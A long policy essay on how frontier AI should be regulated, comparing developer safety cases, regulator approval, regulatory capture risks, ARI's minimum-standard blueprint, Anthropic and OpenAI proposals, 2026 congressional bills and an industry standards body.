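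As evidence, the developer reports how it identified the risks, which experts helped set the red lines, and how the model performed in tests. It includes the test script so that a reviewer can repeat the tests. It also forecasts how much the model could improve after release.

None of this evidence measures a risk of one in ten million. A developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk was that low. The risk figure therefore depends on judgements about which abilities are dangerous and how likely people are to misuse them. Buhl and colleagues expect that early safety cases may use broader objectives, or measure abilities as a stand-in for risk.

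It also matters who chooses the objective. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk, and gives illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a loss of human control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set the objectives but that developers can too, in which case reviewers should assess the choice. Otherwise, a developer might choose a lenient limit and meet it without improving anything.

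Writing the argument down is also useful after approval. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a team that learns from social media of a new way around a model's safeguards. The team can consult the safety case to decide whether the remaining safeguards are enough. The explanation in the safety case could also help another company judge whether a safeguard would work for its own model.

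Developers have begun to use safety cases. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted that no frontier company had yet published a safety case, and proposed building them into companies' safety frameworks. By March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* described an approach to safety cases that frontier developers had adopted. The method is still unfinished, and *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, outlines open research questions about how to design and use it.

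### From one approval to a general rule

A regulator's approval shows that a measure is good only if the regulator can tell good measures from bad ones. Schuett and colleagues assume that safety practices are easier to judge than to specify, and that regulators have or will soon have some of the necessary expertise. Where regulators lack it, they can ask independent experts. These assumptions are plausible for a safeguard that a reviewer can test by attacking it directly, but less so for an argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

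A reviewer can improve a plan that they could not have written themselves. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona one night in 2018. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, which could have averted the crash. They would reserve formal approval by a regulator for cases that call for stronger oversight, such as when a company's training methods are known to make models leak sensitive information.

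Copying is the least developed part of the argument. Buhl and colleagues advise companies to share their safety cases with governments, consider giving outside researchers and the public redacted versions, and exchange lessons with one another. But they do not explain why a company would help its rivals. A developer whose new safeguard lets it release a powerful model first will want to keep the details secret for as long as it can, so the commercial reward that encourages invention also discourages sharing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says only that sharing information about safety work "could conceivably create efficiencies".

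Regulators could spread good safety practice themselves. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators might publish guidance on which standard arguments they find acceptable. Later applicants would then know what had worked, although the regulator would have to leave out trade secrets and anything that would help people defeat safeguards.

Safety practices already spread among frontier developers. After METR developed its model for safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted versions of it, and 16 companies promised similar policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. State legislatures later made such policies compulsory without waiting for a regulator to approve any, so policies can spread and become law without approval. Approval might still help companies identify which policies are worth copying.

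For the last step, Buhl and colleagues propose that regulators keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as the technology advances. Suppose one company builds the first model able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the regulator approves its safeguards. When a second company reaches the same level a year later, the regulator could require those safeguards by rule. The first company may by then have a more capable model and would have to write a new safety case for it.

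This is a good answer to the objection that codification just produces more outdated rules, because the rules would cover only abilities that regulators already had experience with. But safeguards that work for one model may fail for another with similar abilities, and Buhl and colleagues themselves describe frontier systems as varied and lacking standard designs. Coglianese and Crum give a simpler example of a measure ready to become a rule. The law could require chatbots to provide details of a crisis hotline when users ask how to harm themselves. They would keep the company's general duty to look for new risks alongside any such rule.

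Schuett and colleagues want rules to become more specific over time. Standards bodies could write some of the details, but industry may dominate them. A regulator can limit this danger by keeping the power to decide whether a company that follows a standard has complied with the law.

### Whether rules are easier to lobby

Buhl and colleagues argue that "a rulemaking process may be an easier target for industry lobbying" than the review of safety cases, in reply to the concern that companies will gain too much influence over their regulator if they write the proposals. They make the claim in one line of a table, without evidence. One reason to believe it is that a weak rule benefits every company, so they can pool their money and lobbyists to get it. A lenient decision about one company's model may do nothing for its rivals, who might even prefer the regulator to be strict.

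However, rulemaking is usually easier for outsiders to follow. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that rules are typically public and clear, while safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret. A consumer group that could object to a bad rule may never learn why a regulator accepted a bad safety case. If other companies can rely on the decision as a precedent, they will also share an interest in it being lenient.

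The same row of the table contains two concessions. Reviewing a safety case takes subjective judgement, which gives officials more room to do undue favours. Officials who do not have to specify adequate measures themselves may also rely more on industry for information and develop less expertise. The second concession is a particular problem for the wider argument, because a regulator that never learned to specify good measures would struggle to turn approved ones into rules.

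Schuett and colleagues want regulators and developers to work closely together, and suggest that some regulators might be based permanently in developers' offices. They warn regulators to guard against capture and to build their own expertise. Buhl and colleagues propose more specific protections, such as publishing the reasons for decisions, auditing the reviewers and allowing appeals. A regulator could also have an independent group write a "risk case" that argues against the developer.

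### When specific rules would be better

Buhl and colleagues accept that inadequate safety cases will sometimes pass review, and that a regulator may treat similar companies differently. Rules usually give developers more certainty than safety cases do and are often cheaper to follow. Safety cases suit frontier AI partly because there are few developers and they can afford the cost, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether the number will stay small.

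They worry most about the quality of the reviewers, who would need technical expertise, access to the models and the power to demand information. Governments might have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them. Without progress on such problems, they say, relying on safety cases "may be inadvisable". They suggest starting with a provisional advisory body that would gain the power to decide only later.

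Schuett and colleagues would lean towards rules if policymakers could already describe adequate measures, if universities or others could invent them as well as developers can, or if legal certainty became a key goal. Such rules might limit the computing power used in training or ban models with certain abilities. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues did not think these conditions held for frontier AI as a whole, but they thought some rules were already possible, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

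## The argument that developers' proposals lead to regulatory capture

A developer could gain control over its regulator even if every official is honest. Under a proposal-and-approval regime, the developer chooses the safety measure, runs most of the tests and argues that the results are good enough. An official can reject that argument only by finding a flaw in it, and the developer knows far better than the official where the flaws are. The process that Buhl and colleagues hope will spread good measures could therefore spread weak ones just as well.

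### Why an industry might want regulation

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, whose article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) made the idea famous. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The state can forbid people to do business, which even the largest company cannot do to its rivals. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would use it to keep new firms out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler also cited building codes, which construction unions had used to oppose labour-saving materials.

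ProMarket (2021) explains why voters do not stop regulatory capture. Producers can organise because they are few and well informed, while consumers are many and mostly uninformed. Suppose a lenient approval policy saved each of five developers $100 million a year and cost each of 300 million people $2. The public would lose $100 million more than the companies gained, but hardly anyone would campaign to save $2.

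Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But they also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a regulator concerned only with the public interest would have done.

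Moss and Carpenter think that companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors (*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*). They call such weakening corrosive capture. In AI, it would mean that the regulator accepts poorly supported safety cases from every developer.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later economic models of how firms gain influence, including models in which officials hope for jobs in industry and models in which firms lobby by supplying information or put pressure on officials. The review builds on a model with three levels, typically a legislature, a regulator and a firm, in which the regulator knows things the legislature does not. A regulator who finds a problem can therefore keep quiet about it, and the firm has a reason to reward the silence.

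### Choosing which results to show

A developer can also mislead a regulator with results that are all true. Suppose developers propose 100 safety measures, of which 30 are adequate. A test passes adequate measures 90% of the time and inadequate ones 20% of the time. If each developer runs the test once and reports the result, 27 adequate measures and 14 inadequate ones will pass. A measure that passed then has about a 66% chance of being adequate (27 in 41).

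If each developer may instead run the test three times and show the regulator only a pass, almost all of the 30 adequate measures will pass at least once. The chance that an inadequate measure fails all three tests is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so about 34 of the 70 inadequate measures will also pass at least once. The chance that a measure with a reported pass is adequate falls to 30 in 64, or about 47%.

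A regulator that does not know about the other tests will still put the chance at 66%. If it saw all three results and only one was a pass, it would put the chance at about 3%. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, so a developer that merely repeated the same test under the same conditions would gain less. But a developer that can vary the instructions, tools and model version has many opportunities to get a good result.

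The Food and Drug Administration partly avoids this problem by requiring companies to get its permission before studying a new drug in people, so it knows which trials are under way. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) contrasts this with several ways an AI regulator could lack information, such as when it observes the developer but not all of the tests. Requiring developers to register each safety test before running it would help if someone could detect unregistered tests.

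A company can also overwhelm a regulator with information. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting large volumes of technical material. For example, a developer might send a 2,000-page safety case to an office with three reviewers, who would have to take most of it on trust.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The findings therefore give little support to the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They are less relevant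 to approvals, where the applicant may be the only party that submits anything and much of the evidence comes from its own tests.

A regulator can depend on companies for information without being captured. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which a regulator of a complex industry pursues the public interest but needs specialised information from firms. Its decisions may favour the industry as a result, but they may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter add that some complex fields, such as American drug regulation, escape this dilemma. If McCarty is right, a run of decisions that favour developers is not enough to show capture. One would also have to ask whether the regulator could have obtained better information elsewhere.

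### What experts reported about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who work on AI policy how companies try to influence it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

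| Route | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
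| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or offer favours such as speaking engagements | 4 |
| Information overload | Submit more than officials can assess | 1 |

Several interviewees thought companies set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. This later happened in some American states. Wei and colleagues caution that this influence can be beneficial. A company's policy may be the best available, but legislators who start from it may never consider a stricter one.

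Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they serve the public by doing what the industry wants, which Moss and Carpenter call cultural capture. The interviews offered mixed evidence of this, as seven interviewees worried about the status of technical experts and executives, but none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry. An approval regime would bring regulators and developers into much closer contact, particularly if regulators worked in developers' offices, as Schuett and colleagues suggest. Regulators would also learn a great deal about the models this way, so it is hard to gain that knowledge without risking capture.

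Interviewees disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered in early 2024, though some expected this movement to increase once rules were in force. Companies would be eager to hire the people who wrote the first rules. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU AI Act. Under an approval regime, an official who knows which arguments the agency has accepted would be especially valuable to the next applicant. Banning officials from taking such jobs would reduce the temptation, but it might also discourage experts the regulator needs from joining.

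Lobbyists could try to influence an approval agency directly or through the legislature that sets its powers and budget. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Buhl and colleagues reply that rulemaking may be easier to lobby than case-by-case review, but companies that can afford to lobby one can probably afford to lobby both.

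Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured. The interviews record the perceptions of a small group, at a time when nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. They therefore show which kinds of influence experts thought companies were using, but not how those would work on a regulator with the power to approve or refuse developers' proposals.

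### Approvals that only large companies can afford

Even an approval process that improves safety can push small firms out of the market. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. A $10 million safety case for an AI model would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but would use up half the budget of a company with $20 million.

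One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because small companies cannot compete anyway. This is a good reply for the most expensive models, but it is weaker for companies that modify existing models, or if training becomes cheaper. In those cases, Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to be less able to comply with demanding requirements.

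Stigler's own evidence shows that politics sometimes favours small firms. When the American government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. A legislature could likewise exempt small AI developers or pay for their reviews. But an exemption makes sense only if small developers' models are less dangerous.

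Technology companies also may not want these barriers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors. Large companies could still benefit from barriers they did not ask for.

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks making the complaint about cost and delay. He warned that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while China imposed no such constraints. The article responds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but health inspectors already know how to check a kitchen, so a new restaurant does not have to invent a way to prove it is safe.

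### What the critics of 2026 objected to

Much of the criticism in 2026 targeted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had published a framework for regulating companies like his. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* accuses him of wanting, like any other chief executive, "to write his own rules". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues from the political right that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. A company's interest in a policy is a good reason to examine the policy carefully, but it does not show that the policy is bad.

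The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout makes a broader argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She says AI companies want a federal agency to license large models, freedom from state laws, and immunity from the antitrust law that stops competitors from colluding. She opposes all three, partly because "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". She would rather strengthen liability law and let state attorneys general and private citizens enforce it, so that companies could not escape the law by capturing one federal agency. She credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

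Teachout's criticism applies to any new AI agency, including one that wrote every rule itself. An approval regime could partly address it by leaving liability and state enforcement in place. Teachout accepts that expert agencies can help if other enforcers back them up. Liability alone may not be enough for the worst risks, since a company that caused thousands of deaths might be unable to pay for the damage.

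In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about institutions. They object that the government keeps relying on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is mainly concerned with self-regulation. As its title suggests, his *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* is directed at companies that police themselves, rather than at a regime in which a regulator can refuse their proposals. But Wheeler has also criticised approval. In a 2024 article summarised in Ray's Curation (2024), he called licensing AI impractical and anti-competitive, but still wanted a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce standards. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition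 and safety*, which he co-wrote, warns of a "race to the bottom" if those standards do not apply to everyone.

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Timothy Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution. This is a reason to keep developers from designing the approval process and its criteria, though it does not settle whether they should be able to propose measures under criteria that someone else has set.

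### When officials use approval as leverage

Some critics fear the reverse of capture, in which officials use their power over approvals to control companies. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model and needs permission to release it might agree to demands unrelated to safety. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner predicts "ideological litmus tests" for AI models under a centralised regime. *Law Proofing the Future* also lists biased and selective enforcement among the dangers of laws written for a particular technology.

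Officials may be able to exert this pressure without an approval regime. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) describes "off the books" regulation in which American companies keep national security officials informed about their progress. The companies want to show officials reasonably safe products, because an alarming one might lead to formal restrictions. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government could also act abruptly. A formal process with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might give a developer more protection than it has now.

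Other industries could also lobby the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the groups whose interests AI threatens. Doctors' organisations, for example, might ask a regulator to reject a medical model on safety grounds when their main concern is their members' income.

Officials need discretion to judge an untried measure, and the fears of favouritism and coercion both arise from that discretion. The two can also occur together, if officials give a company an easier safety review in return for doing what they want on another matter.

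### How approval can favour large firms without capture

Large firms may do well under an approval regime even without improper influence. Carpenter showed this in "Protection without Capture" (2004), which models a regulator that learns about products over time and responds to political pressure. For example, a regulator that has reviewed five AI models from one developer knows how that developer runs its tests and whether its earlier reports were accurate, so it may need less new evidence to approve the sixth. A newcomer with an equally safe model would have to wait longer.

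This would still be bad for the newcomer, and a government might want to correct it. Limits on lobbying would not address the regulator's unfamiliarity with new firms, but early meetings or public test methods might.

Repeated dealings with a regulator can also make companies behave better. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs future approvals and has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. Frontier developers, which release new models often, would have a similar reason not to hide a failed test, but only if the regulator is likely to find out.

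Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it do more harm than good. Suppose a regulation prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million, and industry influence reduces its benefit by $30 million. This is weak capture. The regulation is still worth $30 million a year, so it would be better to reduce the influence than to abolish the regulation. If the influence cost the public $70 million instead, the capture would be strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but Dal Bó judged in 2006 that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce. With so little evidence, it is hard to be very confident either way.

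### Why drug approval may be a poor model for AI

Carpenter's work on approval draws heavily on the Food and Drug Administration, and he doubts that its methods would transfer easily to AI. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator decides from the results whether the firm may go ahead. Approval regulation works for drugs partly because every pill contains the same molecule and because researchers can count known harms, such as liver damage, in large groups of patients.

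An AI model is harder to define than a drug. Its developer or a customer can change its abilities after approval by giving it more training or new tools, so a regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Nobody has established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI comparable to the early signs of liver damage. Testers who try to make a model misbehave mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the designers of stress tests for American mortgage institutions before the 2008 financial crisis, who did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

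The timing of approval is another difficulty. A company can abandon a drug without endangering anyone, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. A regulator might therefore need to approve a model's training, before there are any test results to judge, as well as its release.

Even for drugs, regulators struggle to enforce what companies promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies. AI regulators would have one advantage, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could help detect it.

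These difficulties strengthen the case that approval would lead to capture, because a regulator without good measures of risk has to rely more on the developer's account. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, however. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with lighter requirements and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen before regulators had learned enough.

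## The argument for a government minimum standard with outside checks

Even if developers know more than anyone else about how to make their models safe, it doesn't follow that they should decide how safe is safe enough. On a third view, developers contribute to safety standards, but a government agency writes them and makes the final decision on whether each developer meets them. The most detailed version is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026.

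In a letter of 16 September, organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards (ARI, 2026). They also want mandatory independent audits, because companies can limit the scope of voluntary ones.

### A minimum that can rise but not fall

The blueprint covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Each must publish a safety framework covering five risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control. For each risk, the developer explains how it tests for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, and which results would trigger safeguards.

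So far this resembles the state laws that require developers to publish frameworks. But after the first round of filings, a federal regulator would write minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on developers' commitments and research, government analysis, independent studies and examiners' findings. ARI wants the regulator to use its own judgement instead of averaging what companies already do. The regulator should consider what developers have shown to be feasible, but it may ask for more.

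The regulator can therefore raise the minimum for every developer when one finds a better measure. Suppose the minimum requires safeguards that stop 90% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and one developer shows that it can stop 99%. At the next review, the regulator could require 99% from all of them. Rivals would have to catch up whether or not they wanted to copy the measure, which fills a gap in Buhl and colleagues' argument for safety cases. If the standard specifies only the result, the first developer can keep its method secret.

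However, a developer that shows it can reach 99% may have to reach it from then on. Soviet factory managers often held back production for a similar reason, because beating this year's quota would raise next year's. AI developers should have less reason to hold back, since a higher minimum also burdens their competitors, and a developer that can meet it cheaply may welcome it. The regulator would then have to work out whether the new measure is really safer or just suits one company's technology.

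The rule that standards never fall applies to the level of protection. If a future model refused to help with weapons even without a filter on its answers, the regulator could stop requiring the filter, as long as the public was no less safe than under the previous standards.

### Who would check the developer

ARI distinguishes compliance, whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy, whether that framework meets the federal minimum. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that can break into a defended company network unaided. An examiner checking compliance would ask whether the developer tested for this ability and restricted access. An examiner checking adequacy would ask whether the developer should have acted earlier, when the model could break into a weakly defended network.

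Private verifiers could eventually help with compliance, but the government would never delegate adequacy. Compliance checks would pass to verifiers in three phases:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer for each risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

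A risk would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that there were enough accredited verifiers for it. Even in the third phase, the government would do some of the examinations itself, so that its staff keep their skills and can check the verifiers' work. ARI expects the government to need help with the volume of examinations, but designed the scheme to work even if a good market in verifiers never develops.

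Under this scheme, the developer proposes its own measures and the government judges them, much as under plan approval. The main difference is that examiners review frameworks continuously and a release does not generally have to wait for a decision. But if someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the blueprint calls for development or deployment to stop until the dispute is resolved, so an examiner's objection would have almost the same effect as a refusal.

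Named senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model to address dangers that the standards did not anticipate. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic (2026) proposed its Advanced AI Framework in June. Developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's assessment.

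Anthropic offers several options for blocking a dangerous model. In one, an agency could act if the evaluator lacked time, access or qualifications, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, whereas ARI's scheme leaves that assessment to the government. Such a bar would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but it would also leave the government unable to act when the developer and its evaluator were both wrong.

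In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, but it was weaker in some respects. The framework had suggested licensing evaluators, pooling their funding and sometimes assigning them at random. As Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft instead let evaluators certify themselves. It also did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

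The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not direct the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

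Hashim thinks the draft came from a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch had treated it capriciously. That worry is reasonable after the export controls of June 2026, but courts can also limit abuse by reviewing orders after officials issue them, as in ARI's blueprint. Anthropic has said it will revise part of the bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company found its wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough".

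A blueprint OpenAI published in June would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and then prevent states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Since those laws rely mainly on publication, the plan could turn a modest minimum standard into a maximum.

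OpenAI asked for more in September. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company's proposed mandatory requirements included common testing protocols, independent assessment, and an alignment evaluation that a model would have to pass before deployment. The alignment evaluation would constrain developers only if someone else decided what counted as passing.

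### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, comes close to the third position. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license independent verifiers. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for both sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the rules must cover verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding, but that only a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office that would write them.

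ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a different bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in early September that congressional sources considered this bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to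 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A duty of care does not set a detailed minimum standard. A developer would have to argue, much as in a safety case, that its steps were reasonable, and the secretary or a court would have to decide what "reasonable" means for a technology with little history. The talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports Cruz saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

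### A standards body run by the industry

While Congress debated, the largest developers began to organise their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers.

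FINRA is a private body, but it must file its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can reject them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies planned to start their body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would therefore copy FINRA's self-regulation without the federal check.

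*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of The Information's reporting for Chinese readers, says the new body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and decide which models need evaluation. The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first evaluations, though those companies could fall under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its standards.

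An industry body might still make useful proposals. If it agreed on a good method for testing models, a federal regulator could adopt the method without letting the body decide who passed.

| Proposal | Who sets the test | Who checks | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | The government, later with accredited verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
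| Anthropic's June framework | Mainly the developer; an agency could set standards for evaluators | An independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Anthropic's October draft | No agency could set safety standards | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| OpenAI's proposals | Common protocols, with a stronger CAISI | Independent assessors | A model would have to pass an alignment evaluation |
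| Senate draft | A general duty to take reasonable steps | The commerce secretary could demand proof | The federal government |
| Industry standards body | The body itself | Outside testers and accredited auditors | No government official |

### Markets in regulation

Private checkers could have a much larger role than ARI gives them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve it, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

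A private regulator that invented a better test could sell it to every developer, so good practice might spread even if developers kept their own methods secret. But developers might prefer to buy from the least demanding regulator. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who made this criticism of Anthropic's October draft and predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

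In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used evolutionary game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. They warn against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies will learn which regulators are thorough and behave well only with them, so the thorough regulators will catch nothing and earn nothing. Under their alternative, "vigilant incentives", the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

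Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million more than a superficial one, and developers behave safely only under thorough audits. Superficial auditors catch one unsafe developer in five. If the government pays $10 million for each unsafe developer caught, a thorough auditor loses $3 million per audit, while a superficial one earns $2 million on average. With vigilant incentives, the thorough auditor earns $7 million. The superficial auditor earns only $2 million on average if the government discovers every unsafe developer it missed, but $8 million if the government discovers just a quarter of them.

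On these numbers, thorough auditing pays better only if the government discovers more than 37.5% of the dangers that auditors miss. The scheme therefore requires a government that can find those dangers itself, which supports ARI's demand that federal examiners keep doing some of the work.

### Setting a minimum without a good measure

A minimum standard must specify what developers have to achieve, but nobody yet has a reliable measure of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe. ARI would base standards on what models can do and how developers behave. An examiner can check whether a model broke into a test network and whether the developer then restricted access. Establishing that the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder, and a standard that covers only what is easy to check could encourage box-ticking.

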